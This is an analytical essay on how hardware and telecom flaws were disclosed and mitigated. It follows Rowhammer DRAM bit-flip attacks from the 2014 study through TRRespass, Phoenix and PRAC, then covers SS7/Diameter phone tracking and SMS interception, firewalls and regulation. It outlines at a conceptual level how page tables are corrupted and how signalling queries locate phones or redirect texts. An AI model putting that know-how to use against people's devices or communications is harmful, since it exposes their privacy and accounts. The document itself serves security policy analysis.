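Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs published the first academic study of the problem in June 2014, which *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) later summarised. The researchers bought modules (the small boards that hold memory chips) from three manufacturers and connected them to a test device that let them control every command exactly. They filled a module with a known pattern, activated a single row once every 55 nanoseconds for 64 milliseconds, and read the whole module back to look for changes. They repeated this for every other row.

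Bits flipped in 110 of the 129 modules, or 85%. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. The worst had as many as 10 million errors in two gigabytes. The team also ran a few lines of code on ordinary computers, flipping thousands of bits on the Intel machines and a few dozen on the AMD machine.

The weakest cells flipped after 139,000 activations. At 55 nanoseconds each, these take 7.6 milliseconds, so an attacker could fit them into the normal 64-millisecond refresh period eight times. Doubling the refresh rate shortens that period to 32 milliseconds, which is still four times as long as the attacker needs. In the team's measurements, errors disappeared only when every row was refreshed at least every 8 milliseconds. That is eight times the normal rate, and each refresh uses power and delays other work.

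Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called PARA. Every time a row closes, the chip or the controller makes a random choice, and with a probability of 1 in 1,000 it refreshes one of the two neighbours. Any given neighbour therefore has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a refresh at each activation. The chance that it gets none during 139,000 activations is

(1 − 1/2,000)^139,000,

or about 1 in 10^30. PARA needs no memory of which rows a program has used, and it slowed the team's test programs by 0.2% on average. An attacker who knows exactly how it works gains nothing from that, because nobody can predict the random choices.

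### From one bit to the whole machine

The 2014 paper predicted that someone could turn the flaw into an attack with "some engineering effort". Nine months later, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two working attacks in a post on Google's Project Zero blog.

The more serious attack used page tables, which the operating system keeps to record which piece of physical memory each of a program's addresses refers to. Only the operating system may change them, because a program that could edit its own table could give itself access to everything in memory. But the tables are stored in DRAM, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them.

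The attacking program first hammers its own memory to find a cell that flips. The attacker can choose a cell in advance because bit flips are usually repeatable. In the 2014 tests, more than 70% of the affected cells flipped in all ten runs. The cell's position matters because flipping the highest bit of the location in a page table entry would make the entry point beyond the end of the machine's memory, while flipping a low bit would make it point to some other real location.

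The program then returns the piece of memory with the weak cell to the operating system and maps the same file into its address space thousands of times. This makes the operating system create page tables until they fill most of the memory. Filling three gigabytes took about three seconds. One of the new tables will probably contain the weak cell.

Finally, the program hammers the rows next to that cell. An entry that used to point to the file now points somewhere else, probably to one of the program's own page tables, since they fill most of memory. The program is allowed to write to its file, so it can now write to its own page table and use it to reach all of physical memory. In the demonstration, the program overwrote the start of a utility that runs with administrator rights and then ran the utility.

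The other attack escaped from Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted code safely. Google blocked it by forbidding CLFLUSH in that system. Operating systems could not do the same for ordinary programs, because the processors offered no way to turn the instruction off. Turning it off would not have helped for long, since other researchers caused bit flips without it, from JavaScript, in the same year. Later attacks reached phones, other customers' virtual machines on shared cloud servers, and remote computers over a network.

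### What the vendors had known

The industry knew about Rowhammer before the public learned of it from the 2014 paper. Intel had observed Rowhammer failures in 2012, according to *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026), a post on Intel's website. Patent applications with "row hammer" in their titles were dated January 2014. Seaborn and Dullien also noticed that LPDDR4, a standard for low-power memory from the industry body JEDEC, already included two defences. The standard referred to a "victim row" but did not use the name Rowhammer. In the abstract of their 2015 Black Hat talk, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, they complained that the industry had known about the problem for a while and had rarely mentioned it in public.

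Seaborn and Dullien suggested an innocent explanation, that vendors had thought of Rowhammer as a reliability problem. A memory engineer who sees occasional errors under extreme use would naturally think of crashes before attacks. But security researchers had known since at least 2003 that random bit flips could break a program's defences. Seaborn and Dullien argued that more public discussion would have exposed the danger sooner. The first full attack came nine months after the 2014 paper, which supports their argument.

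The vendors had found the flaw themselves, so no outsider had set a deadline for disclosing it. As long as a vendor believed the flaw was not a security problem, it did not have to decide when to tell its customers.

Some vendors then seem to have addressed the problem without announcing it. Seaborn and Dullien hammered one laptop's memory and got a bit flip in less than five minutes. After they installed the latest BIOS, the built-in software that sets up the hardware, a flip took almost 40 minutes. They guessed that the update had raised the refresh rate. The laptop's owner would have had no way to know that the problem existed or that the update had only reduced it.

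Seaborn and Dullien asked vendors to publish which chips were susceptible and what protections each chip, processor and BIOS contained. Without this information, a test could prove that a machine was vulnerable but not that it was safe. They withheld the names of the laptops and memory makers in their results because their sample was too small to be representative. Kim and colleagues had also identified the manufacturers only as A, B and C. Withholding the names was fair to the manufacturers, but a customer who read both publications still could not tell which memory to buy.

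### Target Row Refresh

The makers' main answer was Target Row Refresh (TRR), which they promoted for DDR4, the generation of memory after DDR3. TRR is meant to detect which rows a program is hammering and refresh their neighbours early. Vendors advertised the new modules as free of Rowhammer, but they did not publish how their versions of TRR worked, so even large customers could not check the claim.

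Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues from VU Amsterdam, ETH Zurich and Qualcomm tested the claim in *TRRespass* (2020). They first tried all the standard attacks on 42 recent DDR4 modules and got no bit flips. They then used a programmable memory controller to examine individual modules.

With refreshes turned off, which also disabled TRR, bits in one module flipped after 50,000 activations. The team then hammered two rows and added refresh commands one at a time. They counted 2,866 flipped bits with no refresh, a single one with one refresh, and none with two or more. TRR evidently acted whenever the controller sent an ordinary refresh. With more aggressor rows, however, extra refreshes stopped helping after a certain point, and the team concluded that this module could track only four aggressors at once. When they hammered five rows at the normal refresh rate, bits flipped again. A module from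 another maker could track six rows, and hammering seven defeated its TRR.

The number of rows an attacker can hammer is also limited. At about 45 nanoseconds per activation, 1.4 million activations fit into 64 milliseconds, so if each aggressor row needs 50,000, the attacker can hammer at most 28 rows. Hammering many rows would have been much harder with older memory, where the weakest cells survived almost three times as many activations. As makers fitted more cells into each chip, the cells became easier to disturb, which left attackers with enough activations to overwhelm the protection.

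Because every maker's TRR was different, the team wrote a program, also called TRRespass, that tries random combinations of rows on an ordinary computer. It found bit flips on 13 of the 42 modules, including some from each of the three big makers, and on 5 of 13 phones. Some modules had bit flips only when the program hammered 19 rows. On the weakest module, the program took 2.3 seconds to find a bit suitable for the page table attack of 2015. On another it took more than three hours, and two modules from one maker had too few flips for any of the attacks the team tried.

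The makers' promises had also affected other defences. Each module carries a small chip that stores, for the processor to read, the number of activations its rows can withstand. This value was "unlimited" on 40 of the 42 modules, including 11 of the 13 that failed. One Intel server processor from 2013 had a memory controller that refreshed rows when a program exceeded the module's stated limit, so it gave no protection to modules marked "unlimited". The four consumer processors that the team tested had no such protection, presumably because Intel considered it unnecessary with memory sold as Rowhammer-free.

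The team told the affected companies in November 2019, with help from the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, and published on 10 March 2020. The flaw stayed secret until the agreed date, but those four months could not be used to repair existing DDR4 modules because their TRR cannot be updated. VUSec, the group at VU Amsterdam, wrote on its project page that "we cannot fix these hardware bit flips post-production". Some modules still had bit flips even when the refresh rate was doubled. The group had "no real answer" for worried customers asking which module to buy, since a module that passed the test might fail against a better pattern.

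VUSec also published the TRRespass program, which let owners test their machines but also gave attackers a starting point. This is easier to justify than publishing attack code for a flaw that will soon be patched, because DDR4 owners would be vulnerable for as long as they kept their memory and had no other way to check the manufacturers' claims.

### Phoenix

DDR5 memory refreshes its cells every 32 milliseconds, twice as often as DDR4, and has a more elaborate form of TRR. In practice, it resisted Rowhammer much better than DDR4 did. In March 2024, an attack called ZenHammer produced the first bit flips on a DDR5 module, and AMD (2024) published a response. At that point, no one had used such flips to take over a DDR5 computer.

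In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google bypassed the new TRR in DDR5 memory with an attack called Phoenix. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new TRR has far fewer blind spots than the old one, spread over many refresh intervals. An attacker has to hammer at exactly the right moments in a pattern that covers thousands of refreshes. DDR5 memory gets a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds, and a program that misses one is out of step from then on. Earlier methods could not stay synchronized for long enough. The attack detects when it has missed a refresh and shifts its pattern to compensate.

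The attack flipped bits on all 15 modules the researchers tested, and it gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reported that the modules dated from 2021 to 2024 and that the computer had an AMD Zen 4 processor. SC Media reported that 73% of the modules exposed the encryption keys of a neighbouring virtual machine, and 33% allowed an attack on sudo, the Linux tool that grants administrator rights. DDR5 chips also correct some errors internally, but the ETH group said it had proved that this does not stop Rowhammer (The Hacker News, *RowHammer Attack*, 2025).

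All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, which SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* calls the largest DRAM maker. The researchers tested only one maker's modules because working out each secret protection took so much effort, and they warned that nobody should regard other makers' DDR5 memory as safe. Secrecy made the attack more laborious, but it also meant that the public learned about only one company's products.

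The researchers told SK Hynix, the processor makers and the major cloud companies on 6 June 2025. According to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reserved an identifier for the flaw on 17 June and published it on 15 September, 101 days after the first notice. Google, which runs one of the largest clouds, had known from the start because its researchers took part in the research.

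The Phoenix embargo was more useful than the TRRespass embargo because owners could get a working mitigation from it. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4%, and AMD released BIOS updates for desktop and laptop computers at about the time of publication. But a higher refresh rate only gives the attacker less time between refreshes. Doubling it had already failed against some DDR3 and DDR4 modules, and tripling it has only been shown to work against the patterns Phoenix used.

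### Graphics memory, and how common the flaw is

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own DRAM, and for a decade researchers had attacked only the memory attached to ordinary processors. In 2025 a University of Toronto team showed with GPUHammer that attacks on GPU memory are practical. Two papers from 2026, both cited in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), went further. GPUBreach used Rowhammer to gain extra privileges on a GPU, and GDDRHammer used modern GPUs to attack other parts of the computer. Getting from a study of bit flips to control of a machine took about a year for GPUs, compared with nine months for ordinary memory.

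The number of vulnerable machines is much harder to estimate. The best-known figures for hardware found vulnerable are 110 of 129 modules in 2014, 15 of 29 laptops in 2015, 13 of 42 DDR4 modules in 2020 and 15 of 15 DDR5 modules in 2025. None of these comes from a random sample of computers in use. The researchers tested whatever they could buy or borrow. In the 2015 test, 16 of the 29 laptops were the same model, and all the modules in the 2025 test came from a single maker.

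The figures depend on both the memory and the quality of the attack. All 42 DDR4 modules would have passed a test in 2019, but nearly a third of them failed in 2020, although the chips had not changed. A low figure may only mean that nobody has found the right access pattern yet.

DDR4 cells were clearly more vulnerable to Rowhammer than DDR3 cells, but DDR5 may not have continued the trend. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, tested two DDR5 devices and found their cells about as vulnerable as those in DDR4, although experts had expected them to be worse. Two devices are too few to show whether this holds for DDR5 in general.

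### Counting every row

No version of TRR could track every row, so all of them relied on guesses about which rows were being hammered. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) removes the guesswork by giving every row its own counter. When a row's count passes a threshold, the memory chip alerts the controller, which holds back other traffic while the chip refreshes the rows at risk. Hammering more rows does not help the attacker, because the chip never runs out of counters.

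JEDEC added PRAC, which Google had helped to develop, to the DDR5 standard in 2024. *MOAT* (2024) starts from that update and presents a design for using such counters securely. Kim and colleagues had already discussed counting activations in 2014 but considered the extra hardware too expensive. PRAC also takes time, because the chip has to update a counter at every activation and the controller has to allow for this.

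PRAC is close to a complete fix for Rowhammer in new computers, though their memory cells are as easy to disturb as before. It doesn't protect old computers, even with new memory, because the memory controller must also support it and is usually built into the processor.

Users are still waiting for PRAC. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, which announced Phoenix in September 2025, stated that current DDR5 systems did not support PRAC, but that "upcoming versions" of DDR5 and of LPDDR6, the next low-power standard, would. It gave no date. In July 2026 Cojocar and Leong still described PRAC as an optional feature of DDR5, so a customer can buy a new module that follows the standard but lacks PRAC.

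People who replaced their DDR3 memory with DDR4 had also been told that the new generation solved the problem. Many got memory whose cells flipped after fewer activations, and researchers defeated its protection, TRR, a few years later. The claim that PRAC solves the problem is more credible than the same claim was for TRR, because PRAC's design is public. The DDR5 standard also includes a test mode for checking that the counters work, although this mode, like PRAC itself, is optional.

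### Whose flaw is it?

In Intel's post, Cojocar and a co-author argue that memory makers and processor makers share responsibility for mitigating Rowhammer, because neither can protect a computer alone. Cojocar had earlier helped to show that attackers could get past error-correcting memory.

They have good technical reasons for this. The memory controller handles every request and could easily detect hammering, but it has no reliable map of which rows are next to each other. Memory makers scramble the row numbering inside the chip and replace defective rows with spares in other places. A controller may therefore refresh row 101 to protect it from hammering on row 100 when row 100's real neighbour is elsewhere. The memory maker knows the layout but has traditionally hidden it, along with its own protections, from the companies that build the rest of the machine. Intel says it now works with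 memory makers to get more accurate maps.

The post is less complete about Intel's own part. It presents refresh management, a DDR5 feature, as an example of cooperation. The processor's memory controller is meant to regularly send a command that gives the memory chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. But *McSee*, a 2025 study that recorded the traffic between processors and memory, found that neither Intel nor AMD processors sent these commands, although a third of the DDR5 devices tested needed them for proper protection.

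Intel has a partial defence, since *McSee* also found that Intel's controllers activated endangered rows instead of using refresh management, which the standard did not require them to use. A memory maker could just as fairly reply that its chips followed the standard and would have been safer in a computer that sent the commands. The computer's owner has no contract that covers the combination of controller and memory, and usually doesn't know which protections each relies on the other to provide.

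Cloud companies cannot change either design, but they can raise the refresh rate across their own servers at once. They also buy enough memory to demand information, which a person whose one laptop has the same flaw cannot do. They have the most to lose, because they put different customers' data in the same memory. This probably explains why Google paid for equipment to test DDR5 modules and then helped to break them.

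Cojocar and Leong conclude that researchers should contact computer makers and memory makers as well as Intel, since many of the details "fall outside Intel's control". The Phoenix researchers did roughly this. But telling everyone does not settle who has to act. In the DNS case, each vendor could patch its own software without waiting for the others, whereas a memory maker's improvement against Rowhammer may be useless until processor makers support it. That is why the decision belongs with JEDEC, where both are represented. JEDEC has so far made the most important features optional.

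Intel has also started working with independent laboratories that test memory for resistance to Rowhammer and identify the modules they have assessed. Cojocar and Leong admit that these tests had not been a standard part of approving memory for Intel's platforms. Seaborn and Dullien had asked for this kind of information 11 years earlier.

### Did secret protections delay real ones?

The makers' secrecy had some value. A protection that can track only four rows is much weaker once attackers know the number, and TRR stopped every attack that was public when DDR4 came out. Frigo and colleagues estimate that makers had widely deployed it from about 2016, so it held for around four years. DDR5's version held for about as long. Google concedes that these protections make attacks more difficult, and a criminal would need to understand in detail the particular memory in the target machine.

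Four years is long compared with the embargoes on processor flaws, most of which lasted less than a year. But memory often stays in use for more than four years, and an attacker could have defeated the protections earlier without publishing.

The main evidence that secrecy delayed a better defense is the order of events. PARA was published in 2014, with a stated failure rate and a measured slowdown of 0.2%. Memory makers chose TRR instead and advertised the problem as solved, and processor makers then left their own protections out of consumer machines. JEDEC adopted PRAC only in 2024, four years after TRRespass showed that the advertising was wrong. If the memory makers had published how TRR worked, outside engineers could have pointed out its limit on rows without two years of reverse engineering, and probably before DDR4 spread so widely.

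That doesn't prove PRAC would have arrived much sooner. New memory standards take years to agree on, and the makers had good reason to avoid a counter for every row while they believed something cheaper would do. PARA also has drawbacks. It needs the same map of neighbouring rows, which memory makers keep to themselves, if it runs in the controller, and it has to refresh more often as cells get weaker. If 45,000 activations are enough to flip a bit instead of 139,000, the probability of a refresh has to rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000 to give the same protection. Even if the slowdown rose in proportion, it would be about 0.6%, far below the 8.4% that DDR5 owners now have to accept to stop Phoenix.

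## SS7: telephone signalling flaws known since 2008

Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) is the set of protocols that telephone networks use to find each other's subscribers and deliver their calls and texts. A company connected to it can often locate a phone and sometimes redirect its messages. A researcher demonstrated the tracking in a public talk in 2008. There was no embargo beforehand, and nobody was in a position to write a fix. Governments and criminals have both used the flaw since.

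### How a network finds a roaming phone

A mobile operator keeps a database that links each subscriber's phone number to the identity number on the SIM card and to the network where the phone was last seen. Suppose a subscriber from Toronto lands in New Zealand and switches on the phone. The New Zealand operator tells the Toronto operator that the phone has arrived and gives the address of its own network equipment. When someone later sends the phone a text, the sender's operator asks the Toronto operator where to deliver it. The Toronto operator replies with the SIM's identity number and the address of the equipment in New Zealand.

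The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) traces this design to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a few large monopolies ran the telephone networks and trusted one another. SS7 has no encryption or authentication, so an operator that receives a query cannot verify who sent it. Standards bodies added roaming and text messages in the 1990s and 2000s without adding either.

To track a phone, an attacker sends the same queries that honest operators send. The attacker first asks the phone's home operator where to deliver a text, and the reply reveals the SIM's identity number and the network the phone is using. The attacker then asks that network which cell the phone is in, and looks up the cell's position in a commercial database. *Finding You*, by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, reproduces a captured reply that placed a Toronto phone in a single cell in New Zealand. Another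 type of query returned the phone's GPS coordinates.

An attacker can intercept texts by falsely sending the message that announces a phone's arrival on a new network. The Toronto operator then sends the phone's texts to the attacker's network, including login codes from a bank. An attacker can also change a call's routing instructions so that it passes through the attacker's equipment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) notes that the victim may never realise that someone else is receiving the messages. By contrast, when a criminal moves a phone number to a new SIM card, the victim's phone loses service.

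### Why there is no patch

*Bad Connection*, a later Citizen Lab report (Miller and Lange, 2026), says these weaknesses are "not the result of software bugs". The networks are working as designed. A complete fix would have to let each operator verify the sender of every message, and more than a thousand operators would have to adopt it. Any operator that adopted it first would lose roaming in most of the world. Even operators that have closed their own 2G and 3G networks usually stay connected to SS7 so that their customers can roam.

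4G uses a newer protocol called Diameter, which supports encryption and lets networks authenticate each other. According to Miller and Lange, operators have largely left these protections unused and still trust whoever is connected, as they did with SS7. Most 5G roaming also runs on Diameter. Many networks let a travelling phone register on 3G and 4G at once, so an attacker blocked on one protocol can try the other.

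Access has also spread to many companies beyond the original monopolies. To send SS7 messages, a company needs a Global Title, a number that works as the address of a piece of network equipment. National regulators give operators blocks of these numbers, and some operators rent theirs out. Citizen Lab puts the usual price at $5,000 to $15,000 a month. A company that rents one can sublet it, so an operator that receives a message from a Swedish address, for example, may have no way of knowing who is using that address.

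Operators that rent out addresses say the practice has legitimate uses. It lets text-messaging companies reach many networks cheaply and helps small mobile brands that have no numbers of their own. These services are real, but the companies could presumably buy delivery from an operator without also getting the ability to look up where a stranger's phone is.

### Public from the start

In December 2008, the German researcher Tobias Engel presented the tracking method at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. His version used only the query for delivering a text message. The reply identified the switching centre that served the phone, which was enough to tell which city or region someone was in.

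The phone industry did not treat this as an emergency. In 2010 two other researchers presented related work at Black Hat, called the Carmen Sandiego Project. In December 2014 Engel returned to the Congress and showed how to locate a phone to a single cell and reroute its calls. At the same event Karsten Nohl, another German researcher, showed that someone who had recorded a phone's encrypted radio signal could get the key from the phone's network over SS7. In 2016 Nohl demonstrated an SS7 attack for American television on a phone lent to Congressman Ted Lieu, who had agreed to take part. Lieu then called for an investigation.

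In May 2017 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that criminals had emptied bank accounts in Germany. They had stolen customers' banking passwords, then used SS7 to redirect the texts containing the codes that the banks required for each transfer. The operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that an attack in mid-January had come from the network of a foreign operator. In 2019 the news site Motherboard reported similar thefts from customers of a British bank.

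Attack code for the DNS flaw appeared 15 days after the patch, and critics could reasonably blame the publicity. The SS7 thefts became known more than two years after the 2014 talks and more than eight years after Engel's first talk. The thieves may have learned their method from published research. But surveillance companies were already selling phone tracking to governments by 2014, so secrecy would not have kept the method from the buyers with the most money.

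Publication got operators to act, but slowly. Citizen Lab credits the 2010 and 2014 talks, and the press coverage that followed, with creating the market for signalling firewalls, which filter messages coming into an operator's network.

### What a firewall can and cannot stop

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, completed its guidelines for filtering SS7 in 2017. It shares the detailed documents only with its members. The guidelines sort messages by who could have a legitimate reason to send them.

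Some messages make sense only inside a single network, so an operator can block all of them at its border. Others should come only from a visiting phone's home operator, so a network in New Zealand can accept requests about a visiting Toronto phone from its Toronto operator and refuse them from anyone else. Messages that legitimately come from whichever network a subscriber is visiting, such as the announcement that a phone has arrived, are the hardest to filter. A firewall has to check whether they are plausible, for example by rejecting a message that places a phone in Cambodia when it was in Berlin ten minutes earlier.

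Each operator can install this firewall without waiting for the others, but it leaves two gaps. It usually filters messages by their stated source address, which an attacker can rent or forge. It also accepts messages from the home operator as legitimate, so it does not protect subscribers whose home operator is tracking them.

The best figures on the second gap concern Saudi Arabia. After an investigation by The Guardian, Citizen Lab obtained counts of the location requests that the three largest Saudi operators sent to one American network between October and December 2019. The operators sent 7,981,040 requests about 47,556 phones. On the one day with hourly figures, they located each phone about every 11 minutes, and in every hour the requests succeeded for at least 97% of the phones. Ordinary roaming needs far fewer requests. An American firewall that followed the rules would have let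 these requests through, because Saudi operators were asking about Saudi phones. To block them, it would have had to check their volume as well.

Measurements of filtering in general are poor. Mobilesquared, a market research firm, estimated that only a quarter of the world's operators had installed a signalling firewall by the end of 2021, 13 years after Engel's first talk. EPIC cites a 2018 estimate by Positive Technologies, a security company, that attackers could intercept nine out of ten text messages. The company tested networks for operators and sold them protection, so its sample was not random and it had a reason to publicise bad results.

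A different weakness of attack counts is that they can show many attempts without showing how many succeeded. In the first half of 2023, about 171 networks in 100 countries sent location-tracking messages to operators in Africa, according to data that Citizen Lab took from a monitoring project. But much of this data comes from firewalls that had blocked the messages. Operators without a firewall would have recorded nothing, so the data gives little indication of how often attacks on them succeeded.

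In 2017, the GSMA also set up a coordinated disclosure programme for flaws in shared mobile standards that no single vendor can repair. This gives researchers somewhere to report such flaws, which Engel had lacked. The programme is more useful for new flaws than for SS7, because the GSMA can circulate a warning but cannot make an operator act on it. The GSMA's threat-sharing service is open only to members, who paid between $14,306 and $136,460 in 2023. Restricting the guidance may deny attackers some detail about the filters, but it also makes it hard for subscribers, banks and outside researchers to check whether an operator follows the guidance.

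Those who rely on the phone network can partly protect themselves. A bank can stop sending login codes by text, as the US standards agency NIST has advised, and people can use encrypted calling and messaging apps, though neither step hides a phone's location.

### Washington's advisers disagree

In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security reported in a study of mobile security that many organisations appeared to be selling services that could be used to spy on Americans through SS7. The same year, a working group that advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, reported on SS7 and recommended filtering and monitoring. The FCC encouraged carriers to follow the advice but did not require it.

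Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon objected that people from the phone industry had dominated the working group and that it had rejected most of the edits proposed by Homeland Security's experts. The published report does not show those edits, so it is hard to judge how much they would have changed. Wyden also told the FCC in 2018 that a major carrier had reported an SS7 breach in which someone accessed customer data.

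In March 2024 the FCC asked the public whether anyone had succeeded in tracking American subscribers since 2018, and whether carriers had let foreign companies use their Global Titles. According to EFF, the three largest carriers and their trade group, CTIA, answered that their firewalls worked and that they needed no audits.

Kevin Briggs, a telecommunications expert at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent the FCC a very different answer. Writing in a personal capacity, Briggs had seen reports that someone tracked a person in the United States in March 2022 by requesting the cell their phone was connected to, and tracked three more subscribers that April with routing queries. Briggs added that several thousand suspicious messages detected in May 2022 might have hidden other attacks. The filing also mentioned apparently reliable information about eavesdropping, the delivery of spyware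 and attempts by foreign countries to influence voters by text. It ended with "Much more could be said, but this ends my public comments." IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024) quotes a description of the filing as "highly unusual".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because firewalls can block most attacks and still miss determined attempts to locate four people. Briggs did not publish the underlying reports and the carriers did not publish their success rates, but only the carriers argued that nobody else should check.

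### The report CISA withheld

Briggs had helped to commission a fuller account, a 111-page report titled *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*, which outside experts completed for CISA in June 2022. It was unclassified, but CISA marked it "For Official Use Only" and did not publish it. In *Objection to Proceeding to the Nomination of Sean Plankey*, Wyden told the Senate that staff had been able to read it only at CISA's office, in the autumn of 2023. He refused to let Plankey's nomination as CISA director proceed until the agency released the report.

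EPIC requested a copy in March 2024. CISA replied that it had found all 111 pages and would withhold them under an exemption for privileged internal documents. EPIC sued in 2025. That July, as Defense One (2025) reported, the agency announced that it intended to release the report "with proper clearance", and the Senate passed a bill requiring it to. In November 2025, Wyden and Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, were still asking for it.

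EPIC obtained a redacted version through its lawsuit and published it on 19 November 2026. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks and warned that attackers could compromise them from anywhere in the world, according to the Bloomberg investigation *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026). The report covers Diameter as well as SS7, and calls the combination of stolen data and malicious network access the greatest threat to subscribers, as quoted in Politico's *US knew of 'perilous' telco vulnerabilities years before Salt Typhoon hacks*.

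CISA argued in court that the report was privileged, and said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report made technical claims "without presenting the supporting information necessary to verify" them. Briggs told Bloomberg that superiors had said publication would damage the agency's relationship with the phone companies, because the report criticised their security and recommended more regulation.

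CISA's complaint about evidence may be fair, but it does not explain four years of secrecy. It would have been a good reason to ask the experts for more evidence or to publish the report with a warning. Nobody has identified a defence that depended on keeping the report secret. The attacks had been public since 2008, and the report added an assessment of how exposed American carriers were. The carriers' customers could have used that assessment, and foreign intelligence services could largely work it out for themselves by sending queries.

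Wyden has argued that publication in 2022 would have let Congress require better security in time to prevent Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. He probably overstates the case. A former official told Bloomberg that the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said the hackers did not break into the networks that way. General security rules might have helped, but only if Congress had written them and the carriers had complied within about two years.

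When the report was released, CTIA said that it contained nothing new, that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7, and that the industry had dealt with the problem through best practices and newer networks. CTIA was largely right that the attacks themselves were not new. It was also right that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7, but it did not mention that they use Diameter, which allows much of the same tracking. Phones also fall back on older networks when they roam, and Miller and Lange found that SS7 is still critical to roaming, texts and emergency services.

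In 2017 the chip makers angered senators by failing to tell the US government about Spectre and Meltdown. In the SS7 case, a government agency, CISA, withheld the report from most of the others who could have acted on it, though EPIC notes that CISA shared it with some federal agencies and members of Congress.

### Governments as users

States exploit the flaw themselves and also buy access to it. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security owns Gmobile, a mobile operator. Between November 2022 and June 2023, firewalls in several African networks detected surveillance messages from five Gmobile addresses, most of them attempts to locate phones. Citizen Lab concluded that this happened either with the ministry's knowledge or despite the ministry's ownership. Private companies also sell tracking and interception to governments, which then don't need to hack the target's phone or run a network.

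Western governments have had an interest too. Documents from Edward Snowden, which The Intercept published in December 2014, described AURORAGOLD, an operation in which the US National Security Agency spied on the GSMA and on operators' employees. The agency collected the technical documents that operators exchange to set up roaming and searched them for weaknesses to exploit. A security engineer would use the same documents to tell real addresses from false ones.

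Miller and Lange have since traced two tracking campaigns. On 25 November 2024 someone tried to locate a well-known company executive, whose Middle Eastern operator classed them as a "VVIP". The first queries carried a Cambodian address. The attacker then used a series of other operators' identities and switched between SS7 and Diameter to try to get past the firewall. In the other campaign, the attacker sent a text containing hidden commands for the SIM card, meant to make the phone report its position.

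The researchers traced the traffic by comparing each message's route with the one its supposed sender had registered. Messages from five of the ten SS7 addresses they examined had arrived through a company that the operator did not list as its carrier. Diameter messages labelled as coming from Mozambique, Namibia, Lesotho, Morocco, Switzerland and Poland had all passed through one node belonging to an operator in Jersey. Other messages had come through operators in Israel and the UK. Miller and Lange do not accuse any of these operators of taking part, since a customer or an intermediary may have used their equipment. They suspect that commercial vendors working for governments ran both campaigns, but do not name any.

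Filtering rented addresses would not stop an attacker who has broken into an operator. In November 2026 Enea, which sells signalling security, described a group it calls SilentAir. Kovacs (2026) reports in *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks* that the group hijacked equipment inside mobile networks to intercept calls and texts, mainly those of Taiwanese subscribers, and may have links to Chinese hackers. The Hacker News (2026) adds in *SilentAir Hijacks Asian Telecom Networks to Intercept SMS 2FA Codes* that the group captured login codes, which the German thieves had targeted nine years earlier.

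### Rules in place of a patch

Even if no vendor can repair a flaw, a regulator can still change what the companies around it are allowed to do. In March 2023 the GSMA published a code of conduct on the leasing of Global Titles (GTs), the addresses used in SS7 signalling. The code "strongly advises that GT Leasing should not be used" and makes an operator that rents out an address liable for the harm its tenant causes. This was a considerable change of position for the GSMA, a trade association whose members earned money from the practice. But the code was only advice, and that May the Swedish company Telenabler was openly advertising Global Titles for rent. Firewalls were catching tracking attempts from four of its numbers until late June, and Telenabler addresses appeared again in the attack traffic that Miller and Lange analysed.

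Ofcom, the British regulator, went further in April 2025 and banned operators from leasing out UK Global Titles, having judged that the industry's own efforts had not worked. The ban applied to new leases immediately and to existing ones from April 2026, with six more months for two uses. It is one of the few SS7 measures that remove a means of attack instead of relying on each victim's operator to filter well. However, attackers can still rent Global Titles in other countries, and the ban covers only SS7 addresses, while the traffic through the Jersey node used Diameter.

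The FCC, by contrast, withdrew its January 2025 ruling, issued after Salt Typhoon, that an existing wiretapping law obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It did so in November 2025, under new leadership, calling the ruling unlawful and ineffective and pointing to the carriers' voluntary improvements. That same month, Wyden and Warner had asked for mandatory minimum standards. By September 2026, Warner was sponsoring a weaker proposal with the Republican Ted Cruz. Carriers have had voluntary practices for SS7 since 2017, and according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026), the bill would set up a group from government and industry to write new ones.

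### No owner, or too many users?

Repairs to SS7 may have been slow because nobody owns the protocol and nobody is held responsible when it fails, or because governments want to keep their access. Evidence supports both explanations, but they account for different parts of the delay.

There is no complete fix because SS7 has no owner. But an operator can install a firewall without anybody's agreement, so the fact that three-quarters of operators had none in 2021 is better explained by money. Citizen Lab found that some operators put off buying firewalls because they were already renting out access and did not want to disturb those customers. Subscribers cannot detect the attacks, so they cannot complain about them or choose a safer operator. Old technology was not the main obstacle, since operators mostly left the protections in Diameter, the newer protocol, switched off when they built their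 4G networks.

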